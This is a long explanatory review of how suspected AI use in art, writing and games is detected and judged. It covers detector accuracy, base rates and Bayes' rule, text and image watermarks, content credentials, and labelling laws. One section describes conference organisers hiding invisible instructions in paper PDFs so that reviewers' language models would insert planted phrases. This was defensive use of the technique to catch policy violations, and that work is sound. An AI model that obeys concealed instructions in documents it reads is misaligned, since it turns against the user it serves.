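Thakur and colleagues tested whether five neural-network detectors, including one based on CLIP, struggle with unfamiliar models as text classifiers do. They trained the detectors on human art and on pictures by two older diffusion models, then had a newer one, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, make 10,000 pictures in ten styles from descriptions of human artworks. The detectors did well on the older models' pictures but classified many of the new ones as human. The CLIP detector did best. False positive rates on human art stayed between 0.2% and 8.2%, so the main effect of the new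 generator was that more machine-made pictures escaped detection.

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, can also judge whether a picture is AI-generated. In Kim and colleagues' portrait test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%, better than adults in their twenties. Claude Fable 5 identified all 132 AI portraits but also labelled 22.7% of the real photographs as AI-generated. Changing the labelled examples a model saw beforehand, together with ordinary variation between runs, altered about a quarter of the answers at least once. The four older models in Tan and colleagues' test accepted every real photograph but identified, on average, only 6% of the images made by Gemini-3-Pro-Image.

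### What resizing, compression and screenshots remove

Most pictures in a dispute have passed through a website or a messaging app. These services commonly use JPEG compression, which divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and discards much of the finest detail, where many traces are found. Shrinking a picture blends neighbouring pixels, so it can erase a pattern that repeats every few pixels. A screenshot redraws the picture at its on-screen size, and posting the screenshot usually compresses it again. The screenshot also loses any content credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin, and it may add captions and buttons to what the detector analyses.

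How much altering an image weakens detection depends on how the detector was trained. Ha and colleagues found that heavy compression reduced the share of AI images caught by the commercial detector Hive from 97% to 92%. Two other commercial detectors, Optic and Illuminarty, lost two percentage points or less. But adding slight random noise cut Optic's detection rate from 99% to 53%.

*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how captions and other surrounding material affect detection, using 126 AI images both as posted and cropped to the picture itself. Cropping raised the share caught by AIDE, a detector based on visual features, from 12% to 35%. It lowered the share caught by GPT-5.6 Sol from 62% to 34%, probably because captions or visible watermarks had helped the model recognise the fakes.

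### Detectors on images from real use

Laboratory tests usually use pictures straight from the generator. Chandra and colleagues instead collected 1,975 images and 45 hours of video from social media and from TrueMedia.org, a free checking service used largely by journalists. They kept only material with realistic faces, excluding cartoons and artworks. They scored detectors by AUROC, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5. Three freely available image detectors had scored 0.94 to 0.99 on their original tests but scored 0.52 to 0.56 on this collection. The scores of three video detectors fell from 0.87–0.96 to 0.50–0.63.

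One of the image detectors, UFD, flagged nearly every fake, but it also flagged 99% of the genuine images. Another, NPR, flagged 22% of genuine images and missed 71% of fakes.

Commercial detectors did better, and the three best for images were 77% to 86% accurate. They missed 21% to 36% of the fakes, and their published scores imply that they wrongly flagged about 1% to 4% of genuine images. The best commercial video detector was 78% accurate and, by the same calculation, wrongly flagged about a fifth of genuine videos.

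When staff could not trace an item to its source, they judged it by visible signs, and they left out items they could not classify. The collection therefore lacks fakes with no visible signs and no known source, which might be the hardest to detect.

Yu and colleagues avoided this in October 2026 by requiring documentary evidence for every fake, such as the creator's admission, the original photograph or a published investigation. They collected 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. They left out obviously stylised artwork. They counted AI enhancement of a real photograph as AI use, although the line between enhancing and generating can be disputed, as it was in the Nikon video contest.

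| Detectors | AI images caught | Photographs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ten based on visual features (average) | 28% | 12% |
| Six AI models specialised in spotting fakes (average) | 39% | 18% |
| Eight general-purpose AI models (average) | 52% | 6% |
| Best overall: Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60% | 1.6% |

For 37% of the AI images, at least three quarters of the 24 detectors gave the result "real". One detector's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on AI images and on photographs) fell from 95% on earlier tests to 61% on this one. Small edits were especially hard to detect. In one case, somebody had removed two parked vehicles from a photograph to show that a fire hazard had been cleared, leaving nearly all of the original picture intact.

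General-purpose models can use background knowledge in this test that may not help in an ordinary dispute. Kimi K3 flagged a picture of the Hollywood sign burning partly because the sign had survived the fire. A model may also recognise a fake that fact-checkers have already written about. Such knowledge would not help with an unknown artist's drawing of a dragon. Yu and colleagues did not test commercial detectors such as Hive.

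### False positives on human artwork

Both collections exclude the pictures that art competitions and commissioners argue about. Ha and colleagues studied such pictures, but their results are now mainly of historical interest because the detectors and generators date from 2023 and 2024. They collected 280 works in seven styles, including anime, watercolour and photography, directly from 53 artists, and generated 350 AI images in the same styles.

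| Detector | Human artworks wrongly flagged | AI images missed |
|---|---|---|
| Hive | 0% | 3% |
| Optic | 24% | 1% |
| Illuminarty | 67% | 5% |

Hive's result is consistent with an actual false positive rate of about 1%. Hive was also less reliable on pictures treated with Glaze, software that subtly alters artworks to stop image models from copying an artist's style. It flagged 3% of the treated human works and missed 32% of the treated AI images. Artists who used Glaze therefore slightly increased their risk of a false accusation.

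Thakur and colleagues' 2026 false positive rates, up to 8.2%, come from research detectors and cannot be applied to today's commercial products.

An interviewee in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) described friends who draw fan art in a more distinctive style, or record themselves drawing, so that nobody will accuse them of using AI.

### Two game-art disputes

In December 2025, two video games drew criticism over images that players thought looked machine-made. Each game's developer eventually admitted some use of AI, but the admissions covered different things.

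On 3 December the publisher Running With Scissors announced Postal: Bullet Paradise, a shooting game that Goonswarm Games was developing. VGC's *Postal game developer shuts down after its project was cancelled* reports that many players suggested AI had made some of the trailer's artwork. The publisher's co-owner denied it and insulted the accusers. Running With Scissors cancelled the game within two days, saying the accusations had caused "extreme damage to our brand", according to PCGamesN's *New Postal spinoff axed immediately as publisher is "overwhelmed" by gen-AI backlash* (2025). Goonswarm Games announced it was closing after receiving threats and insults.

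ScreenHub's *Postal AI controversy sparks shutdown of Goonswarm Games* reports that the studio first said people had mistaken the errors of a "normal, human art-creation process" for proof of AI. A day after the uproar, according to PC Gamer, the studio acknowledged that its promotional art did "appear to include or be influenced by AI-generated material", but it still denied using AI for anything in the game itself. The players were right about at least some of the promotional art. The admission did not confirm the publisher's broader claim that the studio used generative AI to develop the game.

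The other game, Clair Obscur: Expedition 33 by the French studio Sandfall Interactive, had come out in April. Soon after its release, players shared screenshots of a pillar covered in posters whose text and pictures looked garbled and AI-generated. The studio replaced the posters, and PC Gamer reports that its patch note called one a "placeholder texture". In June, one of the studio's founders told the newspaper El País that the studio had used "some AI, but not much". El País later updated the article to state that nothing in the game was made with generative AI.

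On 18 December the game won Game of the Year and Best Debut Game at the Indie Game Awards, whose rules exclude any game developed with generative AI. According to the organisers' statement, quoted by GamesRadar+, a Sandfall representative had agreed when entering the game that the studio had not used generative AI, but the studio confirmed on the day of the ceremony that it had. The organisers withdrew both awards two days later, The A.V. Club reports. Sandfall said, in a statement quoted by GosuGamers, that some staff had briefly tried AI tools in 2022 to make temporary textures.

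When the organisers disqualified the game, they cited the studio's confirmation rather than the posters, which had been public for eight months before the awards. Their rule covered how the studio had developed the game, so removing the posters could not make it eligible. A judge who examined only the updated version in December would not have seen the posters.

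## What a positive result means for one accused person

In step 4, the accuser concludes that a machine probably made the work. That probability depends on the detector's two error rates, for which companies publish figures, and on the base rate, which the accuser usually has to guess.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule combines these numbers. Its simplest form uses odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. If 5% of the entries in a competition are machine-made, the odds that a randomly chosen entry is machine-made are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. A flag changes the odds like this:

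odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a flag is the detection rate divided by the false positive rate. If a detector catches 90% of machine-made work and wrongly flags 1% of human work, the ratio is 90. If the odds that the work was machine-made were 1 to 19 before the flag (a 5% probability), they are 90 to 19 after it, which is a probability of 90/109, or about 83%.

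A detector with a 1% false positive rate flags one human-made work in 100. This does not make a flagged person 99% certain to be guilty, a common mistake that statisticians call the prosecutor's fallacy. Real World Data Science's *OpenAI’s text classifier won’t calm fears about AI-written homework* (2023) pointed out that OpenAI had published how often its classifier flagged human and AI texts, while teachers wanted to know how likely a flagged text was to be AI-written.

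Careful users of detectors make the same mistake. *Scanning for Pangram errors*, a moderator's scan of 45 old books, explains a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 as a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person wrote a flagged text. At that rate, if 1% of the texts were machine-made and the detector caught 90% of them, a person would have written about one in 90 of the flagged texts.

The table shows the share of flags that would be right for a detector that catches 90% of machine-made work:

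| Share of works that are machine-made | 1% false positives | 0.6% false positives | 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8% | 13% | 90% |
| 1% | 48% | 60% | 98.9% |
| 5% | 83% | 89% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 99.99% |

The mistaken reading is nearly correct in the bottom row, where half the works are machine-made. Schnell describes a detector that correctly classifies 95% of human essays and 95% of machine-written ones. Its flags are right 95% of the time if half the essays are machine-written, but only 16% of the time if 1% are. Researchers often test detectors on collections that are half human and half machine, so the mistake can go unnoticed until someone uses the detector where machine-made works are less common.

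The Super Mario Bros. detector built by Cavilla and Hudson caught every bot run and wrongly flagged about 11% of human ones, which gives it a likelihood ratio of about 8.8. In a test where half the runs came from the bot, 90% of its flags were right. If a leaderboard receives 1,000 runs, of which 10 are from bots, the detector should flag all 10, along with about 112 of the 990 human runs. Only about 8% of the flagged runs would be from bots, and a moderator who banned every flagged runner would ban about 11 honest players for each cheat. The detector could still save the moderator work by reducing the number of runs to examine from 1,000 to about 122.

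### Error rates too small for the test

The best text detectors make far fewer errors, but their exact error rates are hard to establish. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of Epoch AI's 495 human passages as AI-generated, which is still compatible with a true false positive rate of about 0.6%.

Suppose a competition has 1,000 entries, 50 of them machine-made, and a detector catches 45 of those. At a false positive rate of 0.6%, it would also flag about six human entries, and 89% of its flags would be right. At the rate of 1 in 10,000 that Pangram's maker has stated, it would flag a human entry in only about one such competition in ten, and 99.8% of its flags would be right. Epoch AI's result is consistent with both false positive rates, so an accuser who cites that test and claims 99.8% certainty is relying on the company's figure.

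If the detector's errors depended entirely on an author's style, its true error rate could even be about 3%, in which case only 61% of its flags would be right.

The company's figure has some independent support. Pangram wrote in March 2025 that its false positive rate was about 1 in 10,000, ranging from zero for film scripts to 0.23% for recipes. The lower rate it claims for version 4 comes from its own test on a million English web samples, according to eesel AI. Visokay and colleagues ran version 4 on 20,100 web pages from before 2022, and it flagged two, or about 1 in 10,000. Desai and colleagues found that version 4.1 flagged none of 9,687 English documents written by people, although one of the researchers works for Pangram. Given either of these two results, a rate above about 1 in 3,200 is unlikely. Even at that rate, 99.3% of the flags in the example would be right.

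Those tests used mixed collections, but someone accused over a poem needs the false positive rate for poems. At version 3.3's rate of 0.49% for poetry, only 91% of flags in the same competition would be correct. For long creative writing, Masrour and colleagues report a rate of 0.01% on 10,495 texts, which must mean one error. That result is compatible with a true rate of about 1 in 2,200.

### How the work came to be tested

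Suppose the organisers of a writing prize receive 4,750 human-made entries and 250 machine-made ones, and run them all through a detector with a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000. There is a 38% chance that the detector wrongly flags at least one entry across the whole competition. But if it also catches 225 of the machine-made entries, any particular flag has about a 99.8% chance of being right. At a false positive rate of 0.6%, the detector would wrongly flag about 29 honest entrants.

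An honest person's risk of being falsely flagged also grows with each check. An academic quoted by eesel AI estimated that a student submits 500 to 1,000 pieces of work during a four-year degree. If the college checked all of them with a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, about 5–10% of honest students would be falsely flagged at least once by graduation.

Other organisers test only winners who are rumoured to have used AI. Testing fewer people leaves fewer chances for error, but the rumour may have started because the winner's prose sounds like a chatbot's. If the detector responds to the same features, its flag is not fully independent of the rumour, and the published error rate no longer applies.

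Suppose, as an invented example, that a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of human stories overall, and that all of these errors fall on the 2% of writers whose style most resembles a machine's. Each of those writers then has a 5% chance of being wrongly flagged. If readers spread rumours only about them and about people who really used AI, the likelihood ratio of a flag among the accused is 0.9/0.05, or 18, instead of 900. If half of the accused are honest, a flag is right about 95% of the time instead of 99.9%. This problem would not arise if the rumour began because somebody saw the winner using a chatbot.

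The public also hears about flagged winners but rarely about those a detector cleared. If readers around the world check 10,000 honest winners, they should expect about one false flag, and they are most likely to post that result.

Chess investigators face the same problem when they look for unusual scores. In the earlier example, a player matched the engine often enough that an honest player would do as well only once in 490 attempts. Among 1,000 honest players, about two should score that high, and there is an 87% chance that at least one will. An investigator who picks the top score out of all 1,000 and presents it as a 1 in 490 coincidence has not accounted for the number of players searched.

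To turn the 1 in 490 chance that an honest player would score that high into a likelihood ratio, the investigator also needs to know how often a cheat would. If half of all cheats would, the ratio is 245. With one cheat among 1,000 players, the odds after the score are 245 to 999, so the player is about 20% likely to be a cheat. That probability would be much higher for a player with the same score whom an arbiter had already caught with a phone. FIDE's old threshold for cases without other evidence, about 1 in 3.5 million, was strict enough that a search through thousands of players would be unlikely to flag an honest one.

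### When several detectors agree

An accuser can overestimate the weight of a second detector's flag, because two detectors may wrongly flag the same human texts. If two detectors each catch 90% of machine-made texts and wrongly flag 1% of human ones, and their errors are unrelated, two flags have a combined likelihood ratio of 90 × 90, or 8,100. But if the second detector also flags half of the human texts that the first one gets wrong, its flag multiplies the odds that the text is machine-made by only 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and the combined ratio is 162.

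Several detectors can wrongly flag the same essay. In the 2023 test of seven detectors on 91 essays by learners of English, the average false positive rate was 61.3%. If the detectors' errors were unrelated, we would expect all seven to flag about three of the same essays at most, but they all flagged the same 18, probably because predictable prose misled many of them together.

Detectors that work differently can confirm each other's results. Visokay and colleagues compared an open version of Pangram, which learned from examples, with Binoculars, which measures predictability. On 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022, the two detectors flagged 5,278 of the same pages, close to the 5,422 expected by chance. Their false positives were therefore almost unrelated, at least on web pages. The researchers left Pangram 4 out of their main estimate because it tended to miss the same machine-made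 texts as the open version, so including both would have counted some evidence twice.

Accusers also have to count the detectors that disagree. If the second detector in the example clears the text, that result has a likelihood ratio of about 0.1 and cuts the combined ratio from 90 to about 9. Someone who tries seven detectors and mentions only the one that flagged the text leaves out six results like this. If the detectors' errors were unrelated, even a 1% false positive rate for each would give a human-written text about a 7% chance of being flagged at least once.

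### When a flag is strong evidence

Where machine use is common and false positives are rare, doubts about base rates lose most of their force. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. Applicants wrote about five essays each, and from 2023 they had to sign a statement that they had not used generative AI. The researchers ran the essays through GPTZero and Pangram and recorded the share of applicants with at least one essay labelled as AI-written:

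| Year of application | GPTZero | Pangram |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 2021 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 2022 | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 21.8% | 17.4% |
| 2024 | 45.1% | 35.3% |
| 2025 | 56.1% | 45.9% |

The 2022 deadline fell one day after ChatGPT's release, so the first three rows show false positives on the same kind of essay, written for the same readers. Using these rates doesn't require guessing the base rate. If Pangram wrongly flags at most 0.5% of honest applicants, at most 0.5% of all applicants in 2025 were falsely flagged. Pangram flagged 45.9%, so at least 98.9% of the flagged applicants had submitted machine-written or heavily machine-rewritten text. The same calculation for GPTZero, using its worst year, gives at least 97.5%.

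Honest applicants may write differently now than they did in 2022, perhaps because they have picked up phrases from chatbots. But Pangram's false positive rate would have had to rise from 0.5% to at least 23% for half of its 2025 flags to be wrong.

Flags on several essays by the same applicant would strengthen the case further. Errors caused by a person's style should recur across that person's essays, and the evidence from this programme suggests that few errors recurred. Before ChatGPT, Pangram labelled 1.4% to 2.8% of essays as AI-written or mixed, depending on the year. If these errors had fallen on essays at random, about 7% to 13% of applicants would have had at least one, and 6% to 12% did. There could still be a small group of writers whom the detector always misjudges, because such a group would barely change these totals.

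A "mixed" verdict is much weaker evidence than an "AI-written" one. Before ChatGPT, 6% to 11% of applicants had an essay that Pangram labelled mixed but none that it labelled AI-written. In 2025 the share was 17%, so many of those applicants could be honest.

### What an accuser would have to show

An accuser who relies on a flag should be able to say how many human-written texts the detector was tested on and how many it wrongly flagged. Those texts should resemble the disputed one in genre, length and language, because error rates can change greatly from one collection to another. Visokay and colleagues set the open version of Pangram to flag 1% of human texts in a standard collection. At that setting, it flagged 4.5% of English web pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of pages from the same period that mixed English with another language. The test should also have used the same version of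 the detector that flagged the disputed text.

The accuser also needs some evidence of how common machine use is among the works under review. An organiser who has screened every entry can use the calculation from the admissions study. The share of flags that are wrong is at most the false positive rate divided by the share of works flagged. If a detector with a false positive rate of 0.6% flags 30% of the entries, at most 2% of the flags are wrong. If it flags 1% of the entries, up to 60% of the flags could be wrong.

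A fair account would also explain why someone tested this work, how many other works they tested, and what every detector reported. It should include the exact text submitted to the detector, because stray material can change the result. When Isley and colleagues removed headings, essay questions and formatting marks from the applications, 865 essays changed from AI-written to another label.

*AI detectors and the fairness gap*, from the British higher education think tank HEPI, recommends that any institution using a detector publish the false positive rate it assumes and compare that rate with the number of essays it receives. It also argues that a score can justify a closer look but never a verdict. A university might check 100,000 essays a year, of which 5,000 are machine-made, with a detector that catches 90% of the machine-made essays and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 honest ones. It would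 flag about 4,500 machine-made essays and nine or ten honest ones. Each flagged essay would have a 99.8% chance of being machine-made, but the university would need evidence from outside the detector to identify the honest ones.

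## Watermarks, drafts and input recordings as evidence

An accuser who relies on signs in the finished work has to know how often honest people produce the same signs. The accuser may not need to know this if there is evidence of how the work was made. Such evidence can be a provenance record, such as dated drafts or a film of a player's hands, or a watermark, a hidden statistical mark that a generative model puts in its output so that someone can recognise it later.

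### How a text watermark works

A language model usually has several reasonable words to choose from. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a way to leave a pattern in those choices. It works on tokens, but the steps are easier to follow with whole words:

1. Before the model picks a word, software feeds a secret key and the preceding word into a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green half and a red half. The split changes with the preceding word, so no word is always green.
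3. The software raises the model's score for every green word by a fixed amount. A red word can still win if it is clearly the best choice.
4. To test a text, a checker with the same key recreates the split at each word and counts the green words.

A person writing without the model doesn't know the splits, so about half of their words should be green. In a 200-word text, the expected number is 100 and the standard deviation is √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7.07. If the checker counts 129 green words, then:

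z = (129 − 100) / 7.07 ≈ 4.1

About three in 100,000 unmarked texts would reach a z-score of 4. In principle, this rate is the same for a learner of English and a novelist, because the watermark key doesn't depend on writing style.

Short texts are harder to test. If 32 of 50 words were green, the share would be about the same, but z would be only 2.0, and about 3% of unmarked texts would have at least that many green words.

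Editing also weakens the mark, because changing one word alters the split for the next word too. If someone replaced a quarter of the 200 words at random, only about 56% of the pairs of neighbouring words would survive (0.75 × 0.75). The excess of 29 green words would shrink to about 16, and z would fall to 2.3. Rijo (2026) reports a similar drop for OpenAI's own watermark, textGrain, in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. When set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text, the textGrain detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages, but only 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words.

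Some texts leave the model little choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence naming Isaac Newton's most famous work, *Principia Mathematica*. Only one word is right after "Principia", so the watermark can't influence the choice. A stricter version of the green-list method forbids red words. It needs only 16 tokens for a z-score of 4, because all 16 are green, but the model couldn't finish Newton's title whenever "Mathematica" was red.

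### SynthID and the companies that use it

SynthID is Google DeepMind's family of watermarks for text, images, audio and video. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, explain that the text version uses a tournament to choose each token. The model draws several candidates in its usual way, and software gives each one a number calculated from the key and the preceding tokens. The software compares the candidates in pairs, and the one with the higher number advances. A checker recalculates the numbers for the finished text and averages them.

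In a simple case where each number is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the winner between two different words has a 1 three times in four, compared with half the time in unmarked text. When the model draws the same word twice because only that word fits, the winner has a 1 only half the time, so the draw doesn't strengthen the watermark.

| Company | Text | Images | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID, in Gemini since 2024 | SynthID | SynthID |
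| Anthropic | a version of SynthID, worldwide | content credentials | – |
| OpenAI | textGrain, in ChatGPT in the EU; optional for developers elsewhere | SynthID and content credentials | SynthID |

Google also lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao and NVIDIA as SynthID partners. Each company has its own key, so using the same technique doesn't give them a shared detector. Anthropic's checker, for example, can't detect text from Gemini, so someone who suspects AI use but doesn't know which model was used may need help from several companies.

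That help is limited for text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists regulators, the media, researchers and educational organisations among those eligible for its detector, which is in private preview. OpenAI accepts applications only from institutions studying text watermarks and similar questions. A college might therefore get access to Anthropic's detector, but the student it accuses probably could not run the same check. Images are easier to check. OpenAI has a public page for checking its own, and Google has built SynthID checks into Gemini, Chrome and Search, according to EBU Spotlight.

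### What a detected mark proves

A watermark's false positive rate is easier to calculate than a detector's, but the calculation can be wrong. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* that many published rates are averages over all possible keys, while a company picks one key and uses it for every text. If common word pairs such as "of the" happen to be green under that key, ordinary prose will score too high. In their example, nine keys in ten never flag human writing and the tenth flags 10% of it. The average rate is 1%, but a company that picked the tenth key would wrongly flag ten times as much human writing as it expected.

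Dao and colleagues tried 1,000 keys for each of several watermarks. For textGrain, the average false positive rate stayed near 1%, but some keys went well above it. The researchers had rebuilt this detector from a technical report because OpenAI's own is not public. The makers of SynthID set the threshold for its main detector using a sample of unmarked text. Its false positive rate rose on text unlike that sample, and on Python code every key exceeded the advertised rate. In the worst cases in the study, a detector set for a 1% false positive rate flagged more than 40% of unmarked content.

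For watermarks whose error rate is correct on average across keys, the researchers recommend a much stricter threshold. To be 99.5% sure that its key wrongly flags at most 0.5% of texts, a company should act only on results that would occur by chance once in 40,000 times (0.005 × 0.005). The 129 green words in the example are about that unlikely. This correction does not work for detectors that depend on a sample, such as SynthID's. Nemecek and colleagues add that no company has published how it set its detector's threshold, so an accused person can't check which kind of result they face.

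Even a certain detection shows only that a model supplied many of the words. Someone who writes a story in Shona and asks Claude to translate it will get a watermarked text, because Claude chooses every English word. If Claude only corrects the grammar, it may change too few words for the watermark to be detected. If a writer takes a whole plot from Claude but writes every sentence herself, the text will have no watermark. The translated story could break the SCP Wiki's proposed rule, while Wikipedia would allow an editor to use Claude in the same way, so the organiser still has to ask what the model did.

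### Why a missing mark proves little

OpenAI's figures imply that finding a watermark is much stronger evidence than finding none. For an unedited 200-token passage, a detection has a likelihood ratio of 80 (80% divided by 1%). The ratio is still 17 after someone changes a quarter of the words, which would raise a 50% suspicion to 94%. Finding no watermark in the edited passage has a ratio of 0.83/0.99, or 0.84, which would lower the same suspicion only to 46%.

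The true effect is usually even smaller, because the passage may have come from a model with no watermark or from a company whose detector nobody has tried. Developers who run a downloadable model on their own computers can also leave the watermark off. Detection also varies by language, ranging from 42.2% for Romanian to 69.0% for Spanish in OpenAI's test of the 24 official EU languages, before OpenAI strengthened the watermark for languages with weaker detection.

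An honest writer therefore can't clear her name by showing that her essay has no watermark.

### Content credentials

Content credentials are signed records that some programs attach to files. They follow an open standard called C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The coalition had more than 6,000 members and affiliates by early 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID*. The program that makes an image records which tool it is and what it did, then adds a cryptographic signature tied to the file's contents. Anyone can check the signature, which no longer matches if someone changes the file without signing it again.

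A credential can hold much more detail than a watermark, but it is easier to lose. A screenshot or a change of format can remove it, while a SynthID watermark is in the pixels themselves and may survive. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) gives this as the reason for using both on images. If OpenAI's checking tool finds neither, the result is inconclusive.

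A Claude credential on a file doesn't prove that Claude generated it. Claude also attaches credentials to files it has only processed, so a genuine photograph could carry a Claude label if the photographer had asked Claude to convert it to another format.

Some cameras sign their photographs in the same way, which could help a photographer accused of faking a picture. But the signature only shows that the camera took the picture, and a camera can photograph an AI-generated image on a screen.

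### What the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video since 2 August 2026. A later regulation, the Digital Omnibus, gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). Companies that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

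The law exempts tools that only assist with editing and don't substantially change the user's input, according to 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026). It also doesn't apply to content generated before 2 August, according to Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks*. A voluntary code of practice, signed by about 190 organisations, does not require watermarks in code snippets or in text shorter than 200 tokens, about 150 words. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired its drafting, says watermarking harms quality only in very short texts (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, 2026).

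California's AI Transparency Act requires makers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in the systems' images, video and audio, and to offer a free tool for detecting it. The law does not cover text. The state passed it in 2024 and in October 2025 postponed its start from 1 January to 2 August 2026.

Both laws require the companies that provide these systems to do the marking. Over time, the laws should make a missing mark slightly more informative, but mainly for long, unedited work.

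### Instructions planted for a model to find

An organiser who supplies a document can put a mark in it. The machine-learning conference ICML did this in 2026 to find out which reviewers were having language models write their reviews. Some reviewers had agreed to use no language models at all. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, describe how the organisers tested them:

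1. They compiled a list of 170,000 phrases.
2. For each submitted paper, they drew two phrases at random.
3. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF file, invisible to an ordinary reader, telling any language model to include both phrases in its review.
4. They searched the reviews for the phrases, and a person checked every match.

The test identified 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers. ICML deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of those reviewers, who were reviewing in exchange for having their own work considered.

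This test has a known error rate because the organisers chose the phrases at random. If an honest review happened to contain ten phrases from the list, the chance that both of the paper's planted phrases were among them would be about one in 300 million, however machine-like the reviewer's prose. The organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001. Each paper gets a new draw, which avoids the problem with fixed watermark keys.

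The test misses many violations. Most leading models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time in the organisers' trials, but a reviewer who knew about the instruction could remove it, and one who rewrote the model's text might delete the phrases. Paraphrasing with another model may not remove them. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar, Lakkaraju and Shah, 2025), which introduced the method, reports that more than 94% of marked reviews kept their mark after a second model paraphrased them.

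Hidden instructions can also mislead honest people. NeurIPS used them in 2026 too, and *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (The Transmitter, 2026) describes how the computer scientist Sören Auer found one after converting a paper to a Word document. He thought the authors had planted it to cheat and at first rejected their paper. Screen-reading software might read a hidden instruction aloud to a blind reviewer.

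NeurIPS has not published an error rate. Its phrases included "The claims of the paper", which an honest reviewer could easily write. One reviewer found the same instruction in all four of her papers. If the phrases did not vary at random, the organisers would have to measure how often honest reviewers use them, as they would with any other sign.

Planted instructions work only when the suspect has to start from a document the organiser controls, such as an essay question set by a teacher. The judges of an open story competition have no such document to hide them in.

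### Records kept by the maker

People accused of using AI often have to rely on their own records, which vary in what they can show and in how easily someone could fake them.

| Record | What it can show | How someone could fake it | Who may be at a disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft history | The text grew and changed over time | Retype a machine's text and add invented revisions | People who write by hand or delete old versions |
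| File metadata | When a program created and saved the file | Change the computer's clock or edit the data | People who share computers or convert files |
| Layered art file | The picture developed from a sketch | Trace a machine's picture or split it into layers | Artists who paint on paper or on one layer |
| Input log | Which buttons the game received, and when | Write the inputs with software | Players of games that save no log |
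| Hand camera | The player's fingers moved in time with the game | Mime to a recording | Players without a spare camera or who value privacy |
| Replay on original hardware | The inputs really produce the claimed result | Use software to find inputs that work | Players of games with random events or unreliable timing |
| Supervised repeat | The person has the necessary skill | Rehearse one piece in advance | People who are anxious, ill or far away |

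How much missing drafts count against a writer depends on how many honest writers keep them. Suppose that 40% of honest entrants in a writing competition could produce a full set of drafts and that 10% of cheats would fake one. Missing drafts would then be only 1.5 times as common among cheats as among honest entrants. If the organisers announced in advance that winners must show their drafts, perhaps 95% of honest entrants would keep them and half of the cheats would prepare fakes. Missing drafts would then be 10 times as common among cheats as among honest entrants, but a convincing set would be only 1.9 times as common among honest entrants as among cheats, down from four times.

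Records held by someone else are harder to fake. An author can change the date on a file on her own computer, but not the date on which an editor received it by email. File metadata can also mislead, because a word processor's editing time may include hours when the document was open but nobody was typing. In 2026, the Caine Prize's review of a disputed story included both documents from the publisher and a forensic analysis of the author's drafts.

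Game records are more convincing in combination. If a player slows Trackmania down, her log will show faster taps than she made, but a camera will show how fast her fingers moved. She could speed up the film, so a live broadcast or a visible clock helps. Replaying the inputs on a real console, as an engineer did for *Trimming the Herbs*, tests whether they work but not who entered them, because the console accepts the same presses from a person or a circuit board.

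A supervised repeat tests a person's ability, not whether they made the disputed work. Suppose a speedrunner honestly achieves a record that she could match once in 5,000 attempts. In an afternoon of 100 attempts, she has about a 2% chance of doing it again, so failing would be almost no evidence against her. Asking her to perform the individual tricks would be fairer, because she should manage those much more often.

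Writers and artists face a similar problem. A student who spent three weeks on an essay may write much worse in an hour under supervision, especially in a second language or without her usual dictionary. Asking her why she chose her sources and what she cut from earlier drafts would test her knowledge of the essay more directly, although a student who had carefully studied an AI-generated essay might also answer well.

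## How disputes over suspected AI use have been settled

Who has to prove the case and how sure the decider has to be can determine the outcome of a dispute over suspected AI use before anyone weighs the flags, drafts and denials.

### Burden and standard of proof

The burden of proof is the duty to show that a claim is true, and whoever has it loses if there is too little evidence either way. Suppose a poet drafts in notebooks and throws them away, and a detector with an unknown error rate flags her prize-winning poem as AI-generated. She keeps the prize if the accuser has the burden, but loses it on the same evidence if the rules require her to prove that she wrote the poem.

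The standard of proof is how sure the decision-maker must be. Civil courts and many universities in the United States use a "preponderance of the evidence", which means the claim is more likely true than false. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, which is much stricter, though judges seldom put a number on it.

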